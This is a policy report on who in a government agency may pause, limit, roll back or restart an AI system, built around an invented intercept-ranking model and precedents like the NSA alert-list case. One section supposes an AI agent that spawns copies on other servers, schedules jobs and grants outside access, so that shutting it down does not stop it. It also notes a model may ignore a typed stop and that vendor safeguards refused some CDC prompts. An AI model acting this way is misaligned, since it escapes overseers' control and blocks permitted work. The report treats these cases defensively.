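Australia's civilian rules separate the person who answers for an agency's AI policy from the person who answers for each use. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) added designated accountability for individual uses in the current version of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountability*, an accountable official oversees how their agency implements the policy and reports high-risk uses. An accountable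 use-case owner must assess a particular use, monitor it regularly and reassess it when required.

Neither role comes with a stated power to stop an AI use. The agency's internal register must record each owner's name and email address, the risk ratings and whether the use is still operating, but it doesn't have to record who may suspend the use. An agency can assign and record this power itself, since the standard sets only minimum fields and lets agencies give their accountable officials further responsibilities.

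These rules do not bind the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), the bodies most likely to run military or intelligence AI. Both may voluntarily adopt parts of the policy where this does not compromise national security (Digital Transformation Agency, *Implementation*, 2025).

The Australian Department of Defence has its own policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to be accountable for the actions, decisions and outcomes of AI-enabled functions. The role passes to a different official as a system moves from purchase into service, and Defence must document each transfer. Accountable Officers must record and accept the system's risks and ensure suitable human control. These duties give them a strong argument for limiting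 a system that its users can no longer control, but again no express power to stop one. The policy covers two of Defence's intelligence bodies, the Defence Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation, but the Australian Signals Directorate applies its own framework.

Australian Defence and OMB differ on whether a senior official who delegates stays accountable. OMB wants agency heads to be able to delegate accountability for accepting risk along with the work. In Australian Defence, an Accountable Officer can delegate authority or responsibility but stays accountable. If such an officer lets a duty officer switch a system off, both answer for the result, the duty officer for the decision and the Accountable Officer for having chosen and prepared the right person. OMB's approach makes it clearer to the person with the power that the decision is theirs,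 while the Australian rule makes it harder for a senior official to hand a dangerous system to a subordinate and then ignore it. The Australian rule seems safer for grave risks, provided that the senior official does not respond by insisting on approving every stop.

### The European Union's overseers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not specify which post these people must hold. For example, the Act classes a tool that helps officials examine visa applications as high-risk. A junior officer could oversee it if properly trained and given the authority to act, but a director who knew nothing about the tool would not qualify.

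The Act does not define "authority", but its other provisions suggest what the word should include. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and then to inform the provider and the regulator. Because the duty to suspend falls on the organisation, an overseer might have to persuade a manager to act. An agency could avoid this by giving the overseer the power to suspend the system on its behalf.

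These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Act, as amended in July 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as visa assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European defence and intelligence agencies can still adopt the test of competence, training and authority to help them reject candidates who have the rank but lack the knowledge.

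### Mission owner or independent official

The strongest argument for choosing the mission owner is that they know the work. The head of a visa office, for example, knows which decisions are urgent, how staff would cope without the tool and whether a result that looks strange is actually unusual. They already answer for the office's work and can weigh the risks of a faulty tool against those of a growing backlog. An outsider would have to learn all of this while the tool kept running, probably from the mission owner.

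The argument against giving the mission owner this authority is that stopping the tool hurts the owner's own results. If the office has a target of 400 cases a week and can manage only 250 without the tool, the shortfall appears in the next weekly figures, but a wrongly refused applicant may never be counted. The owner may also have argued for buying the tool, which makes its faults awkward to admit.

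Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that pausing the tool loses the office 10 units of work, while leaving it running with a real fault would mean a loss of 20 units for the office and 80 for the applicants. An owner who counts only the office's losses would pause once the chance of a real fault passed 50%, because half of 20 is 10. When the applicants' losses are counted too, the right threshold is 10%. An independent official who counted the harm from a fault but not the lost work would pause too readily, on the slightest suspicion.

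The choice of official should therefore depend more on who suffers from the system's errors than on any general view about insiders and outsiders. When a model misranks intercepted messages, the regional desk misses intelligence it wants, so its head has good reason to stop the model. When a visa tool misranks applicants, most of the harm falls on people outside the office. OMB's preference for mission owners suits the first case. In the second, somebody outside the office should also be able to pause the tool. That person needs regular access to complaints and appeal results, where such errors are most likely to show.

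OMB's compromise gives independence less weight than this, because the person accepting the risk can read the independent reviewer's comments and sign anyway. Britain's Ministry of Defence goes a little further, saying that large projects and those with significant ethical risk should have at least an ethics manager and a means of independent ethics assurance. Neither arrangement gives the independent person the power to halt a running system. No published study appears to have compared how often mission owners and independent officials stop faulty systems, or how often they stop sound ones.

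### Several people may pause, one may restart

An agency can split the authority by letting several people pause a system but only one restart it. Workplace safety rules at US Department of Energy sites offer a precedent. Workers there may stop work when they discover a serious hazard, provided they act responsibly and follow the site's procedures.

Letting any one of several people pause a system makes sense when a pause does little harm. Suppose three people watch a system and each has a 50% chance of noticing a given fault. The chance that the system is paused is 87.5% if any one of them may pause it, but 12.5% if all three must agree. Letting each person act alone also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly pauses the system in 2% of months, it will be wrongly paused in about 6% of months. These figures assume that the three judge independently, and having three people would help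 much less if they all watched the same dashboard.

Restarting a system means accepting its risk again with new information, so the decision belongs to the official who accepts risk for that grade of use. Where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, that official should be someone above the mission owner. Otherwise, the mission owner could undo an independent official's pause within a minute. The privacy officer should not have sole power to restart a system either, because an overcautious one could keep a useful system off indefinitely.

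In the message-ranking case, the engineer, the head of the regional desk and the duty officer could each have the power to pause the ranking, and the deputy director could decide when to restart it. On the night of the faulty update, the engineer would have paused the ranking without changing the model or having to convince the duty officer. The translators would have read the messages in order of arrival until the deputy director had heard her reasons. They would probably have reached some important messages late, but the messages in the neglected dialect would no longer have sat at the bottom of the queue.

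This arrangement has drawbacks. An office that dislikes a tool may pause it repeatedly to make a point, so the list of people who can pause it should be short, and each pause should require a written reason, which can be given afterwards if necessary. The person who restarts the system can also become a bottleneck and needs a deputy. Where switching a system off is dangerous, the people on the list should only be able to order a switch to the prepared fallback.

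### The problem of many hands

Giving more people the power to pause a system may leave each of them less inclined to use it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole.

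The effect can cancel the benefit of having more watchers. If the three people in the earlier example each expect the others to act, each person's chance of pausing a faulty system might fall from 50% to 20%. The chance that anybody pauses it would then be about 49%, slightly lower than the 50% chance with one person who knows the job is theirs.

Some published rules allow accountability to be shared. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies split the role of accountable official among several people or give it to the chair of a committee. It also recommends that they consider sharing accountability for a use of AI between business and technology staff, since neither group understands the whole system. But if both are accountable for everything, each can reasonably assume that the other is dealing with a fault. It is safer to divide the monitoring and make one person accountable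 for whether the system should be running at all. The technology manager might check the model after every update and the business manager might track complaints, with one of them holding that accountability. A committee can review a system every quarter, but it cannot meet overnight to respond to a fault. Its chair can respond if the agency has given the power to the chair personally.

Britain's JSP 936 comes close to this by naming a person for each contributing factor and another who is ultimately accountable. Naming one person can also go wrong if that person takes the blame for a system that others control. The accountable official should therefore always be one of the people who can pause the system.

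### Officials who hold several posts

The opposite problem arises when one person holds several posts that are supposed to check each other. Australia had to address this when its government told public service agencies to appoint chief AI officers by July 2026, in addition to their accountable officials. Of the 106 bodies covered, 104 met the deadline, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). Chief AI officers promote the use of AI, while accountable officials oversee its governance. The Australian Department of Finance's *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS* asks agencies to appoint different people to the two roles "where possible", though smaller agencies may combine them.

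IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, made its deputy director general responsible for both driving AI adoption and being accountable for its risk. It did not want "a dichotomy" between the two jobs, Information Age reported from an audit. This reasoning has some merit, because an official who holds both jobs cannot push a tool into use and leave someone else to deal with the consequences, and does not have to argue with a rival when the tool has to stop. But nobody of equal standing can object if the official remains enthusiastic about a tool that the evidence no longer supports. The Australian Department of Finance warned agencies about the tension of being "both advocate and guardian" and told them to make their plans for managing it explicit. Finance itself gives the jobs to two officials, who jointly chair one AI governance committee, according to its *Artificial Intelligence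 (AI) Transparency Statement*.

American rules combine the two roles in the chief AI officer. OMB also lets agencies give that post to an existing chief information officer, who in some agencies may be the authorising official too. One person could then approve the same file as chief AI officer, chief information officer and authorising official.

A small agency may have to let one official hold several relevant posts. It can at least record every such post that each named person holds, so that readers do not count one official's judgement more than once. It should also give someone who does not report to that official the power to pause the system.

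## Writing the powers, triggers and succession into the designation

Once an agency has chosen its accountable officials, it has to write down what each of them may do, under what conditions, and who takes over when they are away. Many organisations seem not to have done this. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields worldwide. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if one caused harm. The poll did not single out government agencies, so the figures may not hold for them.

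Little of the plentiful advice on adopting AI specifies who may switch a system off. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) drew on more than 1,200 resources for a guide that matches each recommended step to the teams likely to carry it out. They tried not to prescribe specific roles because the guide is for organisations of every kind. The risk questions in the Department of Defense's *Pathway to AI Readiness* cover who authorises deployment and whether the office has protocols for AI security incidents, but not who may halt the system.

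The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under Manage 2.4, in NIST's *Manage*, an organisation should have working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and the responsibilities for doing so should be "assigned and understood". Superseding a system means bypassing it and doing the work another way. An organisation can take any of these steps with a single component, so an official could remove a faulty ranking function and keep the search tool.

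NIST gives five circumstances in which this may be necessary:

- the system has reached the end of its life
- its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance thresholds
- the organisation lacks the capacity to reduce the risks adequately
- the available fixes would not meet legal, regulatory or other standards
- monitoring reveals an approaching risk that nobody can fix in time

An official on a night shift cannot tell whether a risk exceeds the tolerance threshold unless someone has already defined that threshold as a number. NIST's companion profile for generative AI, in the copy on myctrl.tools, adds that organisations should set specific criteria for deactivation and review them regularly. NIST is revising the main framework, so a designation should spell out the duty, not just cite Manage 2.4.

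### What to put in the document

A usable designation records:

- the accountable official's name and post, with a signed acceptance
- the system, its permitted use and the version running
- each power, and whether the official may use it alone
- the conditions for using each power
- the deputies, in order, and the hours they cover
- how the role passes to a successor
- whom to notify, and how soon
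- which records to keep
- what a restart requires, and who decides on it

ODNI asks whether accountable people know that they hold the role, and a signature shows that they do. It also asks whether they are qualified, which takes more work to establish, and what they need to know about the AI to judge its reliability and accuracy. For the message-ranking model in the invented case, that would include recent test results and the languages that the model handles badly. The official would also need clearance to see the messages and a translator to ask about them. An official who lacks any of this should be able to decline the role in writing. The agency then has to provide what is missing or choose somebody else.

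The signatory matters too, because nobody can delegate powers they do not hold. If the head of the regional desk signs the designation, network staff in another division may reasonably ignore an order based on it. The agency head, or someone else in charge of both offices, should sign.

Identifying the version is harder than identifying the system. ODNI asks whether an auditor could tell which version of a model was in use at a given time and which version produced which outputs. A designation that covered only version 4.2 would lapse with the next update, possibly just when someone needed it. It is safer to designate an official for every version of the system in its stated use, and to keep a log that the official signs before each new version goes live. In the invented case, the fault came with an update, and the engineer could have used such a log to see which version to restore.

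### The actions under each power

Tradewind AI's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, divides the powers to modify, limit and stop a system into smaller decisions. It has separate questions about who decides to return a system to an earlier version, retrain it, deactivate it and retire it. These decisions differ in urgency and in how easily the agency can reverse them, so the designation need not give one official all of these powers on the same terms.

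| Power | Action | Usable alone in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Modify | Roll back to an earlier approved version | Yes |
| Modify | Change an alert threshold | Yes, within a range set in advance |
| Modify | Retrain, patch or install a new version | No; testing and a second person's review come first |
| Limit | Remove users, data or tasks | Yes |
| Limit | Have a person check every output | Yes, if enough staff are on duty |
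| Limit | Lift an existing limit | No; the official who approves restarts decides |
| Stop | Suspend the system | Yes, with the fallback ready |
| Stop | Withdraw it permanently | No; other offices may depend on it |

The table lets an official act alone if the agency can undo the action within hours and the action either narrows the system's use or returns the system to a state the agency has already approved. Retraining, by contrast, produces a model that nobody has examined, and it may fix a fault in one dialect but cause another elsewhere.

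The American trading firm Knight Capital shows what can happen without a second person's review. On 1 August 2012 its software, which was not AI, placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, charged the firm with several failures. According to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, these included having no requirement for a second technician to review new code, no adequate procedures to guide employees in a significant incident, and no controls to halt a system that was behaving abnormally.

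Rolling back to an older version may reopen a security hole that the update closed, or the older version may expect data in a format the agency no longer uses. The version log should show which earlier versions are still fit to restore, and the official should be allowed to restore only those.

Tradewind AI also asks whether the person who manages changes can authorise and carry out corrective action and see all the system's inputs, outputs and performance measures. It asks this only about a system in development, but this access is at least as important once the system is live, because an official who has to request test results from another office cannot respond to them the same night.

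### How much a delay costs

Suppose that 100 of the messages reaching the translators each day are important. The ranking model normally puts 2 of them so low in the queue that nobody reads them. After the faulty update it does this to 12, so every day of delay costs 10 extra missed messages:

extra missed messages = 10 × (days to detect the fault + days to find someone who may act + days to fix it)

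If the agency checks the model once a week, a fault that appears just after a check goes unnoticed for 7 days. Staff then spend 2 days finding out who may act, and the rollback takes 1 day. The fault lasts 10 days in total and causes 100 extra missed messages. With a daily check, a deputy staff can reach within 2 hours and a rollback that takes 1 hour, the fault lasts at most 27 hours and causes about 11 extra missed messages. A fault that appeared halfway between checks would cause about 65 under the weekly arrangement and about 6 under the daily one.

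Most of the improvement comes from checking more often. The daily check saves 60 messages, the deputy about 19 and the faster rollback about 10. An agency with an excellent designation and a weekly check could still miss about 71 extra messages. The designation should therefore state who checks the system and how often. ODNI likewise wants agencies to check all AI at a documented interval and asks who is responsible.

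### Setting a threshold that staff can measure

Nobody reads the missed messages, so the agency can't count them directly. It could instead take 100 messages that translators have already judged important, run them through the model each morning and count how many it ranks too low. The agency should use a fresh set each day, with the same mix of languages as the real traffic, because a set without the neglected dialect would not reveal the model's fault.

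The count will vary by chance. Suppose the official must act when the model misses 6 or more of the 100. A sound model, which misses 2% on average, would do so on about 1.5% of days, or five or six times a year. The faulty model, which misses 12% on average, would do so on about 98.5% of days. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch slightly more faults but cause a false alarm about one day in seven, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

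Whether the official should stop the model when it reaches the threshold depends on how good the fallback is. If translators sorting everything by hand would miss 30 important messages a day, stopping the faulty model would raise the daily misses from 12 to 30. On this measure, stopping the model would help only if it missed more than 30. If the translators would miss only 10, stopping the faulty model would be an improvement.

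Limiting the model can work better than stopping it. Suppose that 10 of the 100 important messages each day are in the neglected dialect, and that the faulty model misses all 10 as well as its usual 2 in other languages. The official could stop using the model for the dialect and have translators sort those messages by hand. If the translators missed 30% of the important ones, the total missed each day would fall from 12 to 5.

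| Response to the fault | Important messages missed per day |
|---|---|
| Leave the model running | 12 |
| Suspend it and sort everything by hand | 30 |
| Sort only the neglected dialect by hand | 5 |
| Roll back to the earlier version | 2 |

Rolling back is the best response, and limiting the model is the best way to cover the time until the rollback is complete.

This comparison assumes the official knows how bad the fault is, but at two in the morning the engineer may know only that something is wrong. If the model could be missing either 12 messages a day or 80, suspending it makes sense once the chance of the worse fault exceeds about 26%. Suspending it for an hour while she finds out which fault it is adds less than one missed message, even if it is the milder one.

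The count also gives every important message equal weight. If a group planning an attack speaks the neglected dialect, the 10 messages in that dialect may matter more than all the others. The designation should require the official to act at the threshold and allow them to act sooner.

### When the use is unlawful

Thresholds based on how much stopping a system would harm the mission do not apply to an unlawful use, because an official has no authority to let one continue on the grounds that it is valuable. OMB's requirement that agencies discontinue non-compliant high-impact AI is similar, except that it allows waivers.

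The NSA faced this problem in 2009 with an automated alert list, which matched telephone numbers and was not described as AI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some American intelligence collection, had allowed the agency to collect telephone records in bulk. The agency could search them only with numbers it reasonably suspected were linked to specified targets. Every day, however, it compared incoming records with a much longer list. According to the court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on that list met the standard on 15 January 2009.

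The NSA tried to modify the process before stopping it. Justice Department lawyers learned of the problem on 9 January, and the government notified the court on 15 January. The next day the NSA changed the software to delete alerts from unapproved numbers, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). It then found that it had loaded the wrong list, and on 24 January it shut the process down. Trying a repair first can be reasonable when a system is only inaccurate, because the system still does some good in the meantime, but an agency that finds an unlawful use should suspend it before repairing it.

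Although the government had told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the records were vital to its counterterrorism work, the court barred the NSA from searching them for intelligence without the court's approval in each case. The only exception was for an imminent threat to human life, and the government then had to notify the court in writing by 5 p.m. on the next business day. The court limited the programme without ending it, letting the NSA keep collecting the records. A designation can copy this arrangement by requiring the official to suspend any unlawful use, whatever the thresholds. Where the law allows an exception to save a life, the designation can also name one person who may approve it, with a written report due the next working day.

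The official also needs a way to recognise an unlawful use. A credible doubt raised by anyone is a better trigger than waiting for the agency's lawyers to object. The NSA's lawyers approved the alert procedures in 2006, but the Department of Justice conceded that a close reading of those procedures indicated that the list contained unapproved numbers. Once a doubt was raised, the official would suspend the doubtful part of the use, and a lawyer would have to answer in writing within two working days. Some doubts will prove mistaken and the agency will lose two days' work, so it may want a shorter deadline for systems that are dangerous to switch off.

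Shutting down the alert list did not end the unlawful searches. On 18 February 2009, NSA staff found that a second tool had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The government also acknowledged that, as of August 2006, no single person had fully understood the system's architecture. An official with authority over only the alert list could not have stopped the second tool. If a legal limit applies to a set of data, someone should have the power to stop every automated process that uses the data.

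### Deputies, hours of cover and handover

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) requires US executive branch agencies, including the Intelligence Community, to write down who takes over in an emergency. It is meant for disruptions such as the loss of a headquarters, so it does not require deputies for officials responsible for AI systems, but an agency can borrow much of its wording. Each order of succession must include at least three positions. A written delegation must state the authority and any exceptions, when it starts and ends, how people will learn of it, and whether the holder may pass it on. Agencies must also coordinate the text with their general counsel.

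FEMA encourages agencies to delegate authority to posts instead of named people, presumably so that delegations stay current when people change jobs. It accepts that some delegations need a specific person with training or qualifications, as delegations for AI systems often will. An agency can combine the two approaches by naming the accountable official, listing the deputies by post, and attaching a roster of the current postholders and their telephone numbers. FEMA requires continuity staff to sign an acceptance of their roles, and deputies for an AI system should do the same.

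The designation should also state exactly when a deputy may act. "If the official has not answered within 30 minutes" is much harder to dispute than "in the official's absence", which could leave people arguing over whether an official who is asleep is absent.

The hours of cover should depend on how fast harm builds up. In the message-ranking example, reaching a deputy in 15 minutes instead of two hours would save less than one message per fault, which alone would hardly justify paying someone to be on call all night. Knight Capital's losses averaged more than $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so a deputy who answered after two hours would have been far too late. A system that can do harm that quickly needs either someone on duty who can stop it at once or an automatic cut-off.

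To address ODNI's question about how accountability passes to another person, the designation should include a rule that leaves no gap. The outgoing official should keep the role until the successor has signed, received the necessary access and learned of every open problem, waiver and limit. Otherwise, a successor who does not know that the neglected dialect has been taken off the model might put it back by accident. If the official leaves suddenly, the first deputy should take over at once, and the agency should appoint a successor within a fixed period, such as ten working days.

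### Notices and records

The official should act before notifying people, because a duty to notify can easily become a habit of asking permission. The people who use the outputs need to be told soonest. For example, translators who don't know that the ranking has been turned off will assume that the messages at the top of the queue are the most promising.

Other notices can wait until later the same day. Under Directive 505, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires intelligence elements to have procedures for reporting misuse of AI to their chief AI officer and the appropriate oversight offices. They must also report misuse to the Community's chief AI officer where appropriate. A use that breaks the law is probably misuse, while an ordinary fault is not, so the designation should list contacts for legal problems separately.

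NIST advises organisations to preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review. For the ranking model, these would include the version running, the test results, the rankings and the official's reasons. The agency should also record when somebody noticed the fault, when they reached an official and when the fix took effect, so that it can see which delay to shorten. If the agency knows which version ranked which messages, it can rerun those from the faulty period through the restored version as soon as the rollback is done. The translators may then still find some important messages, though later than they should have.

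### Restarting the system

NIST recommends analysing the root cause of each deactivation and setting criteria for redeployment. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's order gives an example of strict criteria. Before the court would consider letting the NSA resume regular searches, the government had to file:

- sworn statements about the programme's value to national security
- the results of a full review of the NSA's systems and processes, including any new violations
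- an account of the remedies, with a sworn statement that technical fixes had passed tests
- the safeguards and oversight procedures that it proposed to follow

The government had argued that a technical safeguard installed on 20 February 2009 made further court action unnecessary. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court disagreed, saying that "the mere introduction of technological remedies" did not prove that a problem was solved. It pointed out that software changes reported the previous October had not prevented hundreds of further violations. The court lifted the case-by-case requirement in September 2009, after the NSA completed its review, made technical fixes, improved training and added oversight procedures, according to ODNI's *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501*.

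The NSA may have sincerely believed that its February safeguard would work. An office eager to get a system back can easily mistake a plausible repair for a proven one, or fix only the fault it has just seen. The SEC found that Knight Capital had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents and had not adequately considered their root causes. The office should therefore explain in writing what problems the outage is causing and leave the decision to the official who approves restarts.

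Most faults do not need a six-month review. In the message-ranking case, the deputy director who approves restarts could approve in advance a return to any version marked in the log as fit to restore. The engineer could then roll back within the hour, once a second person had confirmed that the restored version passed the morning test. Before a retrained model could be used, the engineer would have to identify the cause of the fault and test the new model on both the messages the old one misranked and ordinary traffic, and the deputy director would have to approve its use. After an unlawful use, a lawyer should also confirm in writing that the restarted system is lawful. If a court or an oversight body ordered the stop, its conditions take precedence.

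The deputy director also needs a deadline, because otherwise a temporary pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If she has not decided within a day, the matter should go to her superior while the fallback continues. She can also restart the model for some languages first, with more frequent tests, and restore the others once the results are consistently good.

### A model designation

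This example is for the invented ranking model. An agency would substitute its own names, times and numbers.

| Item | Text of the designation |
|---|---|
| Accountable official | [Name], head of the regional desk, from [date] until a successor signs |
| System and use | The message-ranking model, in any version entered in the log, to order intercepted messages for the desk's translators; no other use |
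| Qualifications | Training on the model, clearance for all the messages, direct access to test results |
| Powers usable alone | Suspend the ranking; remove languages, sources or users; restore a version marked as fit in the log |
| Powers that need the deputy director's agreement | Install a new or retrained version; lift a limit; restart after a suspension, except with a version marked as fit; withdraw the model permanently |
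| Checks and thresholds | The engineer tests 100 known important messages at 06:00 daily. At 6 or more misses, the official limits the model or rolls it back the same day. At more than 30, the official suspends it unless a limit or rollback can take effect within the hour |
| Legal doubt | The official suspends the doubtful part of the use at once; the duty lawyer answers in writing within two working days |
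| Others who may pause the ranking | The engineer on call and the duty officer in the operations centre, who give a written reason by the next working day |
| Deputies | The deputy head of the desk, then the senior translator on shift, then the duty officer; each may act if the person before them has not answered within 30 minutes, at any hour |
| Notices | Translators and the operations centre at once; the deputy director and chief AI officer the same day; oversight offices as well if the problem is legal |
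| Records | The version, test results, rankings and reasons, with the times of detection, decision and repair |
| Restart | The deputy director decides within one day, on written evidence of the cause and of a successful test by someone outside the desk; if she does not, the agency head decides |
| Handover | The outgoing official briefs the successor on open problems and limits, and both sign; if the post falls vacant, the first deputy takes over at once |
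| Signatures | The agency head, the accountable official and each deputy, with dates |

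## Securing the technical and contractual means to stop a system

The model designation lets the head of the regional desk suspend the message ranking. To use that authority effectively, he needs the test result, someone on duty who can switch the ranking off, and translators who still know how to work without it. When an agency buys its AI, the vendor or a cloud company may control some of these, so the agency should secure them before it signs the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to agree.

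### What an order to stop depends on

A warning has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. If the result of the engineer's 06:00 test goes to a shared mailbox that the official opens at 09:30, a faulty model runs three and a half hours longer than it should. The alert should go to the official's phone, then to the next deputy if the official does not acknowledge it. A missing test result should trigger the same alert, because staff may otherwise assume the model is working when the monitor has failed.

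The control has to work independently of the AI system. Typing "stop" to a chatbot only gives the model another input, which it may misread or ignore. A setting in the message software that sorts messages by arrival time instead of the model's scores will work even if the model has crashed or intruders have altered it. The AI system should not have permission to change that setting.

The agency can also revoke the system's credentials, the keys and passwords that give software access to databases and other services. Without them the system can't read new messages or reorder the queue, even if it is still running on a machine that nobody has found. This avoids disrupting other software only if the system has its own credentials. If the ranking model shares an account with the search tool, revoking that account disables both, and a duty officer who knows this will hesitate to do it.

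Staff also need a list of everything that depends on the system. Many agencies had to identify these dependencies quickly after 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how they responded. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of Health and Human Services, which was also disabling Claude, told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency with a current list would already have known its dependencies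 when the order came.

Blocking a website is much easier than removing a model from everything built on it. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks to keep its users away from Anthropic's tools. Those blocks would not stop a contractor from using the same model on its own network to prepare reports for the department. The list should therefore include contractors' products and name the person who can switch each one off.

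Finally, staff need a fallback they can still operate. Translators who have relied on a ranking for two years may have forgotten how to sort messages quickly by hand, and the agency may have cut translator jobs because the model saved time. A second AI model can serve as the fallback, but two products with different names may run on the same underlying model and fail together. NSPM-11 directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to update their procurement by 3 October 2026 so they can bring in advanced models from several vendors. That should make a real alternative easier to find, though someone still has to set it up for each use.

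### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing files, without a person directing each step. Switching off the model prevents it from choosing new actions, but may not interrupt or undo what the agent has already started.

Suppose an agency assigns an AI agent to clear a backlog of untranslated messages. By midnight the agent has scheduled 40 translation jobs, started three copies of itself on other servers and given a partner agency access to a folder. At 00:10 the duty officer shuts down the original agent. The 40 jobs still run because ordinary scheduling software now controls them. The copies also keep working, and the partner agency can still open the folder.

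To stop the agent fully, staff would have to:

1. revoke the credentials of the agent and all its copies
2. shut down the model wherever a copy is running
3. cancel the scheduled jobs
4. withdraw the permissions that the agent granted and close any accounts it created
5. find and repair whatever it left half done

Revoking credentials comes first because it can disable copies of the agent that nobody has located yet. It may not take effect at once, because some services check only whether a credential has expired, not whether it has been revoked. On such a service, a 12-hour credential issued at midnight would work until noon, even if the duty officer revoked it at 00:10. If the agency issued 15-minute credentials instead, the agent would lose access within 15 minutes of the revocation.

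Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause damage. If the agent is moving records between two databases, cutting it off halfway may leave some records in both and others in neither. The duty officer should therefore have two controls, one that lets the agent finish its current step and another that cuts it off immediately. The agent's actions should be recorded in a log it cannot edit, in enough detail for staff to reverse them.

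An agency can make AI agents easier to stop by limiting them from the start. It can forbid them to create accounts, cap the number of copies, and make every permission they grant expire when the task ends. These limits will slow some work down. The official's designation should also cover the agent's copies and any jobs it has started. Otherwise, the network office may argue that a scheduled job is not part of the system the official is allowed to stop.

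### Who controls a purchased model

Who can physically stop a purchased model depends largely on where it runs. The table gives the usual position, which a contract can change.

| Arrangement | Who can update it | Who can restrict it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cloud | Vendor | Vendor, through filters and account rules; agency, for its own users | Vendor, for everyone; agency, for its own users |
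| Government cloud | Agency approves a new version; cloud company or contractor installs it | Agency; vendor only through training or contract terms | Agency or cloud company |
| Weights held by the agency | Agency | Agency; vendor only through training or licence terms | Agency |

When a system runs in the vendor's cloud, its behaviour can change without an order from the accountable official. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025, a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, but an agency in that position depends on the vendor to lift the limit.

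A government cloud keeps the model on machines reserved for government work. According to the California court, once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the prompts. Claude models also do not receive updates like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Because the cloud company runs the machines, the agency needs arrangements for stopping the model with both that company and the model's vendor.

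An agency has the most control when it holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The agency can then run the model on its own machines and keep an old version as long as it likes. But it also has to fix security problems itself and keep track of every copy, because switching off one server leaves the others running. Any refusals the vendor trained into the model also remain.

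### NSPM-11's limits on vendors

The White House wants vendors to have far less control than the first row of the table gives them. NSPM-11 requires the national security enterprise to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that national security personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies are to do this through contract clauses or other means.

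It is unclear whether government approval would excuse all of these acts or only modification. If it excuses only modification, an agency could let a vendor keep the means to install an approved update, but not the means to shut down a hacked model at the agency's request. The broader reading seems more sensible, since an agency may need a vendor's help to stop a system in the vendor's cloud.

A vendor that runs a model on its own machines can switch it off even if it has promised not to, and a claim for breach of contract will not restore the service immediately. If losing the system would endanger people, the agency should run it in a government cloud or hold the model weights itself.

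To enforce this policy, the memorandum requires the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to direct the termination of contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with NSPM-11's policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads may set up waivers of up to a year where national security requires the relationship, and must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. An accountable official could therefore lose a system that works well, and should treat the end of a waiver as the deadline for having a tested replacement.

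A clause that bars the vendor from stopping a system on its own does not give anyone in the agency the power to stop it. The agency must grant that power to an official, even if it holds the model's weights. The clause can also remove a useful safeguard, because a vendor with many customers may be the first to notice a dangerous fault. The contract should therefore require the vendor to warn the accountable official of any such fault at once.

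### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

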